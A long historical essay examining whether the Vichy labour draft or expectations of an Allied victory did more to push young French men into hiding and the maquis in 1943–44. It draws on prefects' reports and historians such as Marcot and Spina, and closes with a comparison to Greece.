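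The reasons in the C3 study are better evidence than age alone, but veterans gathered them afterwards, and a man might have had several reasons for joining. If the compilers inferred some motives from the men's ages and arrival dates, the 80 per cent figure is partly another measure of age. C3 was also one of the oldest Vercors camps, set up to shelter men fleeing the labour draft, so it probably had more evaders than a camp formed in 1944.

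Nineteen of the forty were workers, eleven were office staff or technicians and five were students. None was a farmer, although the camp depended on farming country. Most came from the surrounding region, which had factories in Grenoble, Romans and Valence. Spina's figures for the Rhône, the department around Lyon, show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Workers made up 58.9 per cent of the men called up there, 67.5 per cent of the evaders and 74.5 per cent of the evaders who joined the Resistance. Evaders who were workers were about 1.4 times as likely to join as other evaders. Workers had been the first to face compulsion, and many had fewer relatives with a farm to hide on.

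The arrival dates at C3 fit the timing of the draft fairly well. Seventeen men came between March and May 1943, during and just after the largest departures for Germany. But twelve did not arrive until 1944, when very few workers were still leaving. Only eight men in the camp were not evaders, so at least four of these twelve must have been evaders, and they had probably spent months hiding elsewhere.

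## What happened to the maquis after departures for Germany nearly stopped?

The agreement of September 1943 suspended transfers to Germany until the end of the year, and few workers were sent after that. If only fear of the draft had kept men in the camps, most should have gone home that autumn, whereas men who had come mainly to fight the Germans should have stayed. Somewhere between half and three-quarters stayed through the winter. This is only a rough test of their motives, because the threat of the draft never quite disappeared and the cold arrived within weeks of the agreement.

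### What remained of the threat

In January 1944 the prefects were still reporting the "happy effects" of the suspension of departures, according to the Ministère du Travail's published monthly summaries. But Vichy was itself undoing those effects. It had registered the men born in 1923 and was now registering those born in 1924. It had promised at least the older group that they would work in France, but there were rumours of a large new levy for Germany. Officials warned in one summary that "terrorist organisations" might regain their credit with the public if the rumours proved true, so they evidently thought the maquis had lost some of it when departures were suspended.

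The Germans were also demanding more labour inside France. In Finistère, at the tip of Brittany, the German command asked for 600 men with picks and shovels in November 1943. By January it wanted 6,483 men a day from about a hundred villages near the coast, and by March 11,000. These men usually took turns and slept at home, so few had reason to go into hiding. But many men whom Vichy drafted for the Todt Organisation's building sites feared they would be sent to Germany next.

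### Regularisation and amnesty

Vichy meanwhile offered evaders a way back to legal life, which it called regularisation. Evaders in the age groups covered by the February 1943 law, those born between late 1919 and the end of 1922, could avoid punishment for ignoring their summons by taking a job in a government office, a public service or a protected factory. Spina also writes that men from the maquis accepted amnesty offers. These offers probably overlapped with regularisation, since a man who left a camp needed a lawful job to stay out of trouble.

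A man who accepted had to trust Vichy to keep its word. The authorities now knew where he lived and worked, so he would be easy to find if the draft resumed. Prefects reported in March 1944 that German officials sometimes took workers even from factories in the most protected class. These factories were also targets for Allied bombers. A Royal Air Force raid on the Peugeot works at Sochaux on 16 July 1943 killed 110 people and seriously wounded 154.

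The offer of a factory job was of no use to some of the people in the camps. Jews, foreign deserters and resisters whom the police had identified would still have had to hide.

The situation was also unfair to men who had obeyed. The prefect of the Eure-et-Loir, south-west of Paris, described workers who had come home on leave after completing one-year contracts in Germany. The Germans had unilaterally extended all contracts, so these men officially had to go back, and they could not renew their ration cards until they were released. Evaders, he pointed out, could stay in France unpunished. He feared the workers would leave home to escape a search and become evaders themselves. By February the police were looking for men who had overstayed their leave. Some were fathers of several children who had gone to Germany only because younger men had failed to appear.

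It is unclear how many evaders accepted. Marcot puts the share at 60 per cent in the Jura and the Haute-Saône. But in January 1944 the prefects' national summary reported "very weak results", despite considerable publicity. In February a report credited Joseph Darnand, head of the Militia and now also in charge of public order, with bringing back "so many" young evaders. In March another summary said that regularisation was proceeding at a normal rate, and gave much of the credit to the information minister, the broadcaster Philippe Henriot. Officials had good reason to flatter both men, so the January report is probably the most reliable of the three.

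Marcot's 60 per cent can still be right for his two departments. His figure covers the whole period, including men who had found protected work before the winter, while the January summary describes how the latest appeal was going. His figure may also count only the evaders known to the authorities, because a man who hid before receiving a summons might have had nothing to regularise.

The high rate of regularisation also doesn't show that the camps lost most of their men. On Marcot's estimate, 20 in every 100 evaders in the Jura joined a maquis. The 60 who regularised could all have come from the other 80, the men on farms or at home. Most of them probably did, since these men had less to explain to the police and were often nearer a factory.

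### Lucien Didier at Peugeot

Lucien Didier worked at Peugeot until February 1943, when he became an evader and hid in a refuge camp at La Planche des Belles Filles, on the slopes of the Ballon d'Alsace in the southern Vosges. After three months he heard that the Germans had classified the Peugeot works as an armaments plant and that the management was taking back evaders. On 17 May he was back at his desk in the tooling office. This was four months before the agreement on protected factories, so some employers and local German officials were letting evaders return to work before Vichy and Berlin made it general policy.

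After the July air raid, Harry Rée, an agent of the British Special Operations Executive, proposed to London that the bombing stop in exchange for resisters inside the plant halting its arms production themselves. The management helped. From 5 November 1943 the sabotage teams carried out sixteen large operations, destroying compressors, furnaces, special lathes, transformers and high-voltage pylons. Marcot considers Didier, by then one of the main saboteurs, incomparably more useful in the factory than he had been in his camp. This seems right, since the men in the camp had only been hiding.

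The evidence that the sabotage mattered is fairly good. Volkswagen supervised Peugeot's production from February 1943, and the historian Peter Lessmann, whom Marcot cites, judged this supervision a failure. He blamed it partly on sabotage, but also on labour problems, Volkswagen's bad planning and the ill will of Peugeot's managers.

Sabotage on this scale needed few people, however, and the plant had some 6,400 workers. Marcot accepts that many of the men who regularised were glad to live a little better and avoided trouble. He also says he cannot measure sabotage across the region. Still, a man who had returned to legal work could protest in ways a man in hiding could not. On 11 November 1943, the day some 200 maquisards paraded through Oyonnax, the entire Peugeot workforce went on strike. Young workers marched through the plant in the national colours, sang the Marseillaise in front of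 German military police, and threw stones at a corporal.

### The winter of 1943–44

Spina estimates that the maquis lost between a quarter and half of its men that winter, but does not divide the losses by cause. A man who went home in December might have been cold, hungry, frightened and tempted by an amnesty all at once. The timing of each pressure and the kind of men it affected give some idea of its importance.

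Cold and hunger affected every camp. In the summer men could sleep under branches, as they had near Izenave in the Ain, but by December they needed solid walls, stoves, blankets and boots. Smoke and footprints in the snow made a camp easier to find, and somebody had to carry food up to it. The review *H. R. Kedward, In Search of the Maquis* reports that the maquis would not have survived that winter without its countless civilian helpers. If so, losses must have varied greatly depending on how much nearby villages could spare and how far their people were willing to walk.

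After the harvest, some farmers dismissed the evaders living on their farms. This did not in itself reduce the maquis, and some of the dismissed men may have gone to the camps because they had nowhere else to go. But it also meant that fewer farms were willing to take in maquisards who could no longer bear the cold. The southern movements' branch at Salins, in the Jura, threatened the farmers concerned with severe punishment.

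Police and German raids killed or captured some men, scattered others and discouraged potential recruits. In March 1944 German troops attacked the maquis on the plateau of Glières, in the Haute-Savoie, after weeks of pressure from Vichy's own forces. The prefect of the Seine-et-Oise, outside Paris, wrote that month that "the sad end" of a number of evaders there was making young men and their parents think. His account is plausible, but the attack came at the end of the winter and cannot explain why men had left the maquis in December.

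According to Spina, the men who had come only to escape the labour draft were often the first to go home and accept Vichy's amnesty. This is the best evidence that easing the draft reduced the maquis. But the prefects' disappointing figures for January suggest that many of the men who left the camps never reported to the authorities. They probably went to relatives or back to farms and waited. Men were still moving between farms and camps, so some of those who left that winter may have returned when the snow melted.

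Spina describes those who stayed as the most resolute, and many surely were. In Musée Voulgre's *Extract from the STO summons received by Abel Brouage in May 1943*, Christian Michaud, a maquisard in the Dordogne, remembered that "we were there of our own free will". He said nothing forced them to stay, so obeying seemed natural, whoever gave the order. But he was recalling a time he was proud of, and men who had left in January might have described the camps differently. Others stayed because they had no choice, such as wanted communists and Jewish refugees, who could not go home to an amnesty. An evader who stayed is better evidence of commitment because he had somewhere to go, though he might simply have distrusted Vichy's promises.

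The law of 1 February 1944 made more people liable for labour service, and a circular of 9 February set up "combing" commissions, which went from firm to firm choosing a percentage of workers to send to Germany or to priority factories in France. Selection no longer depended on age. Workers who had felt fairly safe since the autumn began looking for ways to protect themselves, and one official warned that new defections could swell the armed groups.

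### The recovery in spring 1944

The maquis began to grow again in the spring. The return of the draft does not easily explain this, because very few of the men whom the commissions examined left. By March, the commissions in the Seine, the department that included Paris, had reviewed the staff of 10,337 firms. They had sent 78 men to Germany and 52 to Todt sites, while 208 men and 29 women had started work in priority factories in France. A Paris worker who followed the news from his district could see that he was very unlikely to be sent away.

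Young men were not rushing into hiding that winter either. In January officials expected only about 45 per cent of those born in 1924 to register. In February the share who attended the medical examination was much higher than for the men born in 1922 and 1923. The summary attributed this to most people not yet knowing what the authorities were planning. The resisters who burned 200,000 of this group's registration cards in Paris later that month were therefore destroying records of men who had largely complied.

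Spina argues that the new recruits of spring 1944 were drawn more by the prospect of fighting for the liberation than by the wish to escape the draft. The tiny number of departures supports him, but he gives no survey of motives, and a recruit could easily have had both. A man who had hidden on a farm since the summer of 1943 and joined a camp in April 1944 was an evader by origin, but he presumably left the farm to fight, since it already protected him from the draft. This may be why evaders could remain the core of the maquis until the end of summer 1944 even as new members' reasons for joining changed.

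The camps also had more to offer men who wanted to fight. Allied parachute drops, until then inadequate, increased as the Allies made arming the Resistance part of their plans. According to Chemins de mémoire, officers and sergeants from the army that Vichy lost in 1942 were improving the training. Around the camps, organisers formed companies of men who kept their homes and jobs and would join the maquis only when the fighting began. A man who had regularised his position could therefore prepare to fight without giving up his ration cards.

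### Military weight

The maquis had little effect on the German army. Spina attributes 2 per cent of German losses in France in 1944 to the maquis. That figure includes the months after the Normandy landings, when the Germans were fighting large Allied armies, so any irregular force would have looked small by comparison. It also leaves out what the maquis did besides killing and capturing soldiers, such as cutting railway lines, and it doesn't measure sabotage in factories like Peugeot.

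Even so, the German leadership had gained far more from the draft than it lost to the maquis. The draft had brought about 650,000 workers into German war industry and, by Spina's estimate, freed as many Germans for the army. To the leadership in Berlin, the maquis seemed a late and limited nuisance. Most camps were in thinly populated regions with little industry and few German troops, where the maquis could hide well but do little harm to the German army.

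## How far did people in 1943 expect an Allied victory, and did it affect what they risked?

The maquis could never have freed France on their own, so anyone who hid or fought in 1943 was counting on the Allied armies to win the war. In hindsight, an Allied victory looks very likely. Spina notes that by December 1941 the British Empire, the Soviet Union and the United States were each making more weapons than Germany. But Germany held out until May 1945, partly by using more than eight million forced foreign workers. People in France in 1943 had to guess how the war would go, and their guesses affected the risks they would take.

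### Three different beliefs

People could believe that Germany would lose, that it would lose soon, or that the winners would punish French people who had served the Germans. These beliefs often went together, but they gave people different reasons to act.

A man of 21 who had just received his summons would have had little reason to hide if he believed only that Germany would lose eventually. He might have had to live for years without ration cards, while the STO was supposed to last two years. If he expected peace by Christmas, hiding would have meant a few months on a farm, and he would have had less to fear from Vichy's prison terms, because Vichy was unlikely to outlive the German occupation. An early peace would also have brought him home sooner from Germany, so expecting one did not settle the choice by itself. But the last months of a lost war would have been a terrible time to work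 in a German factory town under Allied bombs.

A man evading labour conscription would have worried less about punishment after the war than the gendarme who came looking for him did. The gendarme had a career and a pension to think about, so he had reason to worry if he expected liberation to come while he was still in uniform, even if he did not think it was close.

### What the sources can show

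Nobody polled the French about the war in 1943. *Les enquêtes sociales sous Vichy* (2014) describes several large sample surveys carried out under Vichy, but none seems to have been mainly about politics. According to Grémy's *Les sondages clandestins de la Résistance en France occupée* (2012), Max Barioux, a resister whose intelligence network the Germans had forced into inactivity, set up a secret polling institute in Paris at the end of 1943. He had to teach himself how to poll, and the institute's polls date from early 1944.

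Vichy gauged public opinion mainly from intercepted letters and its prefects' reports. The letters recorded ordinary people's own words, but writers who suspected that a censor would read them had good reason to leave out any hopes for an Allied landing. Antoine Lefébure, whom Marcot cites, studied the intercepted letters and telephone calls and found that from mid-1941 much of the public blamed Vichy for worsening living conditions. That finding is little evidence of what they expected from the war.

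Prefects depended on Vichy for their jobs, and blaming London was easier than admitting that people disliked the government's policies. Marcot notes that both French and German officials blamed foreign radio first. *Extrait des synthèses mensuelles des rapports des préfets de Vichy* (Comité d'histoire des administrations chargées du travail, 2003) contains only the passages of the monthly summaries on work and related subjects, and has nothing for May 1943 or for August to October. Prefects may therefore have written about a battle elsewhere in their reports even if the printed summaries do not mention it.

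Diaries are more candid, but each covers one person's surroundings. Léon Werth noted in December 1940 that the peasants around him ignored almost everything Vichy did but followed the duel between Britain and Germany. A year later a neighbour told him that many of them would rather see Germany win than Russia, because they feared communism. Pierre Laborie, a historian of French opinion under the occupation, thought people in the countryside suffered from "hexagonal myopia", meaning that they saw little beyond France's borders. Werth's first entry does not fit this very well, and his second suggests that people could follow the war closely without wanting all the Allies to win.

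### From North Africa to Stalingrad

People had already been disappointed once in their hopes of a quick end to the war. In 1940 and 1941 people in Franche-Comté wrote and copied their own leaflets, many of them predicting that the war would soon be over. One from late 1940 announced that 100,000 men stood ready in Paris. Marcot found twenty such leaflets from 1940–41 and only four from 1942. He suggests that some writers had realised the war would be long, though others had probably joined a movement and were handing out its newspaper instead. Even so, after Laval's speech of June 1942 an official at Besançon complained that the majority still preferred to cultivate "its hopes and its illusions" rather than face reality.

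The Allied landings in North Africa on 8 November 1942 revived these hopes. Prefects in the southern zone reported that people were talking much less about the Relève, which had dominated conversation for months. In the north, communists used the news in their propaganda against the departures and called for demonstrations on 11 November, but most people went to work as usual. At an aircraft factory in the Cher, workers delayed leaving at noon to observe a minute's silence, and the German police arrested four of them. By December the Relève was again one of the main concerns in the south, where workers were obeying their orders with resignation.

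The German Sixth Army's commander surrendered at Stalingrad on 31 January 1943. The same day, the prefect of the Haute-Saône wrote that workers dreaded a summons to Germany and did not think they could avoid one. The northern prefects' summary for January mentions the fighting in the east only to say that it had not affected the correct relations between French and German officials. In February, southern prefects reported that people had paid attention almost only to events at home, unlike in previous months.

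Some of the news from Germany that month frightened people. Hitler had announced the total mobilisation of Europe, and the prefect of the Drôme wrote that this caused real anguish. Others feared that Germany would drag France into the war against Russia. These fears were reasonable, since the German army had just lost hundreds of thousands of men and Germany would need more workers to replace the next Germans it called up. Many of the men who left for Germany over the next six weeks probably thought it would lose but had nowhere to hide.

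### Tunisia, Sicily and the fall of Mussolini

On 1 May 1943 the Resistance held its first united national demonstration, directed against the draft. The war news was very good, with the Axis armies in Tunisia less than two weeks from surrender, but the demonstration was a fiasco. Spina explains that few workers were leaving at the time and that there was no particular train for a crowd to gather around. People seem to have turned out more readily over the departure of men they knew than over good news from abroad.

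The effect of the victory in Tunisia itself is harder to judge. The prefect of the Yonne wrote that in May his difficulty had been to find enough names on paper, and that in June and July it had "very clearly become a question of coercion". So the change came after Tunisia but before the Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July, at a time when Vichy was also cancelling the farmers' exemption and farm work was plentiful. The prefects' June summary for both zones attributes the fall in morale mainly to the draft and food shortages.

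The clearest evidence that war news encouraged disobedience comes from July. Mussolini fell on the 25th, two weeks after the landing in Sicily. Southern prefects reported that most people thought recent events abroad might bring an early peace, and that this discouraged summoned men from leaving. In the Hautes-Alpes, nearly 70 per cent of those summoned were failing to appear. An appeal that month promising an amnesty to repentant evaders also had insignificant results. Evaders may have ignored it because they thought the war was nearly over, or simply because they suspected a trap.

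This evidence has limits. The prefects also mentioned discouraging letters from workers in Germany, which had nothing to do with Sicily. News from Rome probably mattered more in the Hautes-Alpes than in most places, because the department borders Italy and was occupied by Italian troops. In the northern zone, one July summary described the number of evaders as generally small, while another reported that it was not falling despite large police operations. The printed passages from the north do not mention the war as a reason for evasion.

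### The autumn without a landing

In September 1943, Vichy's propaganda delegate in the Doubs wrote that people were waiting impatiently for the British and Americans to land, in the same report that complained of foreign radio. Italy's surrender had just become public, so such a mood is plausible. But the delegate had reason to exaggerate, because he had a failure of his own to explain, and his office had exaggerated before. In October 1942 it had reported that revolt was rumbling everywhere and that France was two steps from revolution, while the region's workers were leaving quietly for Germany.

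His remark about the landing is easier to trust because the Resistance was also preparing for one. Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Journal Défense de la France, n°40, 25 octobre 1943* describes an issue of the underground paper *Défense de la France* that told people in Paris and other large towns what to do "in case of a landing" if they did not yet have a precise task. They were to find a weapon, stock up on food and resist fiercely. The editors may only have been prudent, but they evidently thought a landing was close enough for people to start storing food.

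Apart from Corsica, the Allies did not land in France in 1943, and people grew impatient with the western Allies. According to an essay on historiographie.info, Vichy and Gaullist observers both noted that people mocked the slow Italian campaign and resented the bombing of French towns. People also gave Russia most of the credit for fighting Germany and complained that the western Allies had not opened a second front. The two sets of observers wanted to hear opposite things, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. The public's anger at the delay would make little sense if people had expected Germany to win.

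Reports on the draft also suggest that people did not confidently expect liberation by Christmas. In November prefects wrote that people's fears were reviving as the new year approached, when the suspension of transfers would run out. Meanwhile the Resistance was already arguing about what would follow victory. Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Journal Défense de la France, n° 42, 15 décembre 1943* describes an article calling for a new political party, born in the Resistance and led by new men.

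### Bombs on Germany

Allied victories also made Germany a more dangerous place to work, and the Resistance used this in its propaganda. In July 1943 the Franche-Comté paper *L'Est-Libre* warned that workers in Germany could expect fifteen-hour days, hunger and death. According to Spina, some resisters described sending young workers to bombed factories as the "extermination of the French race".

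The best evidence that the bombing of Germany affected behaviour is from January 1944. Prefects reported that the international situation and the many deadly air raids were making men on Todt sites in France more afraid of ending up in Germany. Officials in the south-west had so far met their quotas for these sites without much trouble, but this time they failed, despite German threats. By then very few men were leaving for Germany, so the fear of bombing probably did more to stop the draft from recovering than to cause its collapse the previous summer.

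Some people still went to Germany by choice. The same report records about 200 volunteers in the Gironde between mid-November and mid-January, and 500 applications in the three departments around Nancy. The prefects do not explain why these people volunteered. German officials had agreed that volunteers could replace men already working in Germany, so a few may have been trying to bring someone home.

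### What officials expected after the war

Some resisters were preparing to punish collaborators long before victory looked likely. A home-made leaflet from late 1940 asked readers to collect information on collaborators so that they could be punished later. By 1943 such threats had become common, and they became more believable as Germany lost ground. In November the southern movements' branch at Salins warned mayors, gendarmes and civil servants not to shift responsibility onto a superior or a subordinate, because "justice will be for all".

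The German commander at Besançon also thought the French police were looking ahead. In September 1943 he predicted that they would turn resolutely hostile if things became more serious, by which he presumably meant an Allied landing or a rising. Spina writes that from the second half of 1943 officials, police and gendarmes largely stopped hunting evaders and maquisards. The timing fits the war news, since Italy changed sides in those months.

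But the prefect of the Doubs had complained of soft gendarmes on 4 June, more than a month before the landing in Sicily. Gendarmes were unlikely to tell their superiors that they feared a trial after the liberation, so official reports cannot show how common this fear was. The fear probably strengthened the reluctance many gendarmes already felt and gave the less sympathetic ones a selfish reason to be slow.

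Senior officials may have hoped for a compromise peace rather than an Allied victory. In the introduction to the prefects' summaries, the editor, who signs as M.C., writes that all but a tiny minority of civil servants went on serving the state out of duty and respect for order. Many dragged their feet or played a double game, and hoped to the end for such a peace, fearing that an Allied invasion would bring war to French soil and perhaps worse disorder. The introduction gives no evidence for this, but it would explain why an official might expect Germany to lose and still carry out the draft, since a negotiated peace might have let him keep his post.

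### Hope as a reason to wait

The expectation of an Allied victory could also discourage men from fighting. Roger Bourderon, whom Marcot quotes, studied the Mediterranean part of Languedoc and concluded that hiding with farmers could seem a relatively comfortable way to await the liberation. The French called this *attentisme*, or waiting on events. A man in hiding who expected the Allies to land anyway could reasonably think that his joining the fight would make no difference, while an attack might lead the Germans to burn the village that was feeding him.

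Resisters had long argued about whether to wait before acting. In June 1942 the communist paper *Le Franc-Comtois* called waiting selfish and said it delayed victory. But Marcot writes that the region's non-communist resisters were following a waiting strategy at the time, because the moment to act still seemed far away. They saw little point in recruiting large numbers of people when they could only tell them to be ready.

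In November 1943, prefects reported that people sympathised with the evaders but generally condemned armed attacks, which they tended to blame on outsiders unconnected with the evaders. The prefect of the Tarn wrote that more and more people saw the attacks as a step towards civil war. Prefects liked to report such opinions, but many people did fear that armed bands would bring reprisals.

Waiting became harder when the landing did not come. A man who went into hiding in July 1943 expecting peace by the autumn would have had to stay hidden for another year or so. Disappointment may have been one more reason some men left the camps that winter. By spring 1944 the prospect of a landing was drawing recruits, because a man who joined then could expect to fight within months, with Allied armies in France.

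## Did the draft or the expected Allied victory do more to drive young men into resistance?

The draft probably did more than the expected Allied victory to push young men into hiding and into the maquis in 1943. By the spring of 1944 few trains were taking conscripts to Germany, and the prospect of a landing was probably the stronger draw. Neither explains much on its own, because a man could stay in hiding only if somebody fed him, and the farmers and officials who helped him had their own motives.

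### What each explanation predicts

Young men may have resisted because Vichy was trying to send them to work in Germany, or because they had come to believe that Germany would lose, which made defiance look safer and more useful. Most historians would accept that both mattered, but the evidence should look different if one was clearly the main cause.

| Test | If the draft was the main cause | If the expected victory was the main cause |
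|---|---|---|
| Timing | Disobedience starts with the first compulsory departures in autumn 1942 and rises as Vichy calls up more groups | Disobedience rises after German defeats, above all Stalingrad |
| Age | New resisters are mostly men whom the draft covered | New resisters are of all ages and both sexes |
| Place | Resistance grows most where officials try to take the most men | Resistance grows at similar rates everywhere, because people hear the same news |
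| Easing of the draft in autumn 1943 | Men go home and few new ones join | Men stay as long as they expect the Allies to win |
| Other countries | Resistance is weak where there is no draft | Resistance is similar wherever people hear the same war news |

These predictions are cruder than any historian would defend, since two people could draw different conclusions from the same broadcast. But where one fails, some other factor must have contributed.

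The draft and the expected Allied victory may also have influenced, to different degrees, people's decisions to evade the draft, shelter evaders or fight. A fifty-year-old farmer who hid an evader had not been summoned himself, and a thirty-year-old saboteur might never be. Nobody could have evaded without a draft, but its existence alone does not explain why so many more men disobeyed in July 1943 than in March.

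### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the two causes could combine, and are not estimates of anything.

A man with a summons compares the hardship of going to Germany with that of hiding in France. Going counts as 10, for the separation, the bad food and the bombs. Hiding counts as 1 for each month he expects to wait for the liberation, plus 2 for the risk of capture. If André, the bank clerk who knew nobody in the countryside, expects to wait 18 months, hiding counts as 18 + 2 = 20, so he goes. If he expects to wait 6 months, it counts as 6 + 2 = 8, so he hides.

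If André still expects to wait 18 months but a farmer offers him a bed and work, the monthly burden of hiding falls to 0.4. The total burden is then 18 × 0.4 + 2 = 9.2, and he hides. Without a draft, he stays at home, however soon he expects the Allies.

On these numbers, a man without a farm hides only if he expects liberation within 8 months, while a man with a farm hides if he expects it within 20. In March 1943, most of France was about 18 months from liberation. A man who guessed this correctly would have hidden if he had a farm, but a man without one would have hidden only if he was too optimistic.

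The example depends heavily on assuming that going always costs 10, but an early victory would also have brought André home sooner. If the cost of going fell in proportion, from 10 for 18 months to about 3.3 for 6 months, he would go, because hiding would still cost 8. Good war news therefore favoured hiding only if people thought the last months in Germany would be especially bad, as many did by January 1944 because of the air raids.

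It also makes no sense to ask what percentage of André's decision to hide was due to each cause. If he expects to wait 6 months and has no farm, both causes are necessary, because he would stay at home if there were no draft and go to Germany if he lost hope of an early liberation. If he has a farm, only the draft is necessary.

### Evading the draft

The simple version of the victory explanation doesn't fit the timing, because the largest departures for Germany came just after Stalingrad. The idea that Vichy had backed the wrong side was also older than that battle. On 23 June 1942, the day after Laval announced the Relève, Léon Werth wrote in a diary entry quoted by Marcot that people were telling him there would be scores to settle after the war. Werth was living in the Jura, yet thousands of workers left the region that autumn.

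At first, the draft explains resistance better than the expected Allied victory does. On 21 October 1942 Werth called resistance to the Relève "the first collective fact since the collapse" of 1940. The strikes at Nantes and Lyon came that month, before the Allies landed in North Africa, so opposition to the departures did not depend on good news from the front. But opposing the departures was different from evading them, and most men did not evade. In Franche-Comté, departures collapsed only with the quota due at the end of June 1943.

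Several things changed in the weeks around that deadline. The Axis armies in Tunisia surrendered, Vichy withdrew the farmers' exemption, and the Allies landed in Sicily. Farms needed workers for the summer, and more people knew how to hide a man. The loss of the exemption and the landings in Sicily probably sped up a collapse that had already started. The prefect of the Doubs complained of soft gendarmes and reluctant mayors on 4 June, the day before farmers lost their exemption and five weeks before the landings.

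The only remaining war news is from Tunisia, and the prefects' reports show little sign that it had an effect. Hiding had probably already become less of a sacrifice before the war news made the wait seem shorter.

Differences between regions are also hard to explain by the news. Spina names Brittany as the leading region for evasion, although Bretons heard the same broadcasts and were subject to the same laws as everyone else. He also finds that more men left for Germany where the German presence was denser, which is hard to reconcile with Brittany's high evasion because the Germans were fortifying its coast. Perhaps Brittany's many small, scattered farms mattered more, or work on the coastal building sites gave men another way to avoid being sent to Germany.

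### Sheltering evaders

Most farmers were exempt from the draft until June 1943, but it still affected them. Marcot writes that many had relatives who had to go, and that they feared Vichy would hand them over next. They also resented being used as hostages in a bargain with Germany. On 2 April, while they were still exempt, the prefect of Belfort reported that workers, farmers, tradesmen, industrialists and local notables all judged the STO severely. He favoured collaboration and called the measure "logical and humane" in principle, so he had little reason to exaggerate its unpopularity.

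If the draft was the main cause, sheltering should have increased when farmers' sons were called up. Kedward, in a passage that Marcot quotes, thought it did, writing that a general climate of refusal developed as soon as country people realised that their own young men were not safe. Spina also describes farmers as exasperated when their sons' turn came. But farmers also needed more labour in June, the month of the summons, and the summons cannot explain why people had been feeding men in the hills since March.

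Comparing farmers who had sons of draft age with those who did not could separate these reasons. If the summons mattered more, a farmer with a 21-year-old son should have been readier to hide a stranger than a neighbour with only daughters. If the need for labour mattered more, the neighbour should have been at least as ready. Historians of the maquis have collected many farmers' stories, but neither Marcot nor Spina gives figures for this comparison.

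People did not need to expect an Allied victory to shelter fugitives. Farmers near the demarcation line told researchers that they had helped fugitives cross it to taunt the Germans or to "help these poor people". Marcot notes that people could give this kind of help even if they believed France's defeat was final. Many of these farmers must have taken the risk when Germany seemed to have won.

The prospect of an Allied victory probably had more effect on policemen, mayors and officials, most of whom did not face the draft themselves. But many gendarmes were already reluctant to enforce it before the most dramatic war news.

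A farmer who took in an evader in July 1943 might have agreed to shelter him for a few months and ended up feeding him for more than a year. The expectation of an early victory could therefore have encouraged farmers to start sheltering men, and its delay could have encouraged some to stop. The farmers near Salins who dismissed evaders that November may have done so for this reason, though a simpler explanation is that they no longer needed harvest workers.

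### Fighting

Some people were resisting before either the draft or the expectation of an Allied victory could have influenced them. The young Catholics of Larnod began hiding weapons in 1940, when there was no labour draft and hardly anyone in France expected Germany to lose. Their group had 31 members, 16 of them farmers, and in February 1943 it joined the communist-led FTP. On 26 September 1943 the Germans shot 16 members of this and two other FTP groups at the citadel of Besançon. The youngest, Henri Fertet, was 16, too young for the draft.

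The sabotage squads in the towns, whose members were older, also owed little to evaders. But labour recruitment gave the squads targets that the public was willing to see destroyed. On 29 July 1942 Jacques Renouvin, who had founded the armed groups of the movement Combat, organised the simultaneous destruction of German recruiting offices in eight southern towns. On the night of 2 November the movement Franc-Tireur blew up eleven newspaper kiosks, collaborationist shops and recruiting offices, one of them in the town of Vichy.

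These attacks took place before Stalingrad, most of them while the German army was still advancing in Russia. The squads aimed to frighten people away from the offices without killing anyone. The resister Charles d'Aragon, whom Spina cites, remembered that the public had no objection to these bombings, though it would not yet have accepted an attack on a prefecture. D'Aragon also asked in his memoirs what the Resistance would have been without the STO, and answered that Laval had brought it "the lukewarm and the isolated".

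The target of an attack is weak evidence of the attackers' motive, however. On 28 September 1943 a squad of immigrant communists in Paris killed the SS colonel Julius Ritter, who ran the labour draft in France for Sauckel. According to Spina, the squad did not know who he was, although the killing looks like an attack on the STO.

Draft evaders made up more than half of the maquis in 1943. Spina writes that without the STO the maquis would not have existed. This is hard to dispute for the first camps, since no Resistance leadership had planned them and most of their men were running from a summons. The claim is probably too strong for the whole occupation, because Jews, foreigners and resisters on the run also needed refuges, Guingouin went into hiding in 1941, and by 1944 the Allies were arming groups in the countryside. Without the draft, the maquis would probably still have formed, but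 later and with far fewer men.

Germans in Paris also blamed the draft. Spina reports that the military command, the Gestapo and the ambassador, Otto Abetz, joked that the Secret Army ought to be called the "Sauckel Army", and that Sauckel was the maquis's best recruiting sergeant. They were not neutral, since all of them had to deal with the disorder Sauckel's quotas caused and some were his rivals, but they had good information about the people their police were catching.

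The ages of resisters are also consistent with the draft explanation. People born between 1920 and 1924 made up a quarter of French resisters in 1944. If all birth years were the same size, those five would be about 11 per cent of people aged 16 to 60. Young adults are overrepresented in most armed movements, so the draft cannot explain the whole gap. Women heard the same news as men, but Vichy did not call them up in 1943. Spina writes that the Resistance became more male than ever after the STO began, as one would expect if the draft was bringing men in. But the women who cooked for evaders and hid them seldom belonged to an organisation, so a count of members would miss many of them.

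Jacqueline Sainclivier, whom Marcot cites, found that in Ille-et-Vilaine, the department around Rennes, more people joined the resistance for the first time in 1943 than in any other year. The STO and most of the great Allied victories came that year, so the date of joining does little to show which mattered more.

Neither the draft nor the expected Allied victory explains why evaders in the Jura joined a maquis so much more often than those in the neighbouring Doubs. Young men in both departments faced the same laws and could listen to the same radio broadcasts, so local conditions, such as the Peugeot works in the Doubs, probably account for the difference.

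Changes in the size of the maquis after the draft eased give some support to both explanations. Marcot puts departures from France at 420,000 to 440,000 in 1943 and under 40,000 in 1944. The maquis lost between a quarter and half of its men over the winter, which fits the view that the draft had driven them to join. It then roughly doubled by June 1944, while hardly anyone was leaving for Germany, as would be expected if men were joining because they foresaw an Allied victory.

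This is not quite a clean test of the victory explanation, because the draft had left so many men in hiding, and joining a camp was a smaller step for them than for men living at home. Without the draft, a man who joined in April 1944 might have been at home, with a job and a family who wanted him to stay.

### Greece, where the draft was stopped

Greeks heard the news of Stalingrad in the same weeks as the French, and faced a German labour order at almost the same time. On 30 January 1943 General Alexander Löhr, the German commander in the Balkans, ordered all Greek men aged 16 to 45 to register for labour, in camps if necessary. The decree did not mention work abroad, but as rumours of it spread, people assumed they would be sent to Germany.

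On 24 February a crowd in Athens broke into the labour ministry and set fire to its two lower floors and to records needed for the mobilisation. On 5 March the National Liberation Front (EAM), the main left-wing resistance organisation, called a general strike. About 100,000 people demonstrated in the snow, and police killed five of them. According to German records, 65 per cent of civil servants stopped work. The next day the collaborationist prime minister, Konstantinos Logothetopoulos, announced that no workers would go to Germany.

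The Foundation of the Hellenic World, a Greek historical institution, credits the strike of 5 March with getting the recruitment suspended. A dispatch from Istanbul, printed in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age as *Widespread Riots* (1943), similarly said the Germans had decided not to proceed because the reaction had been so overwhelming. Only 2,653 Greek workers moved to Germany in 1943.

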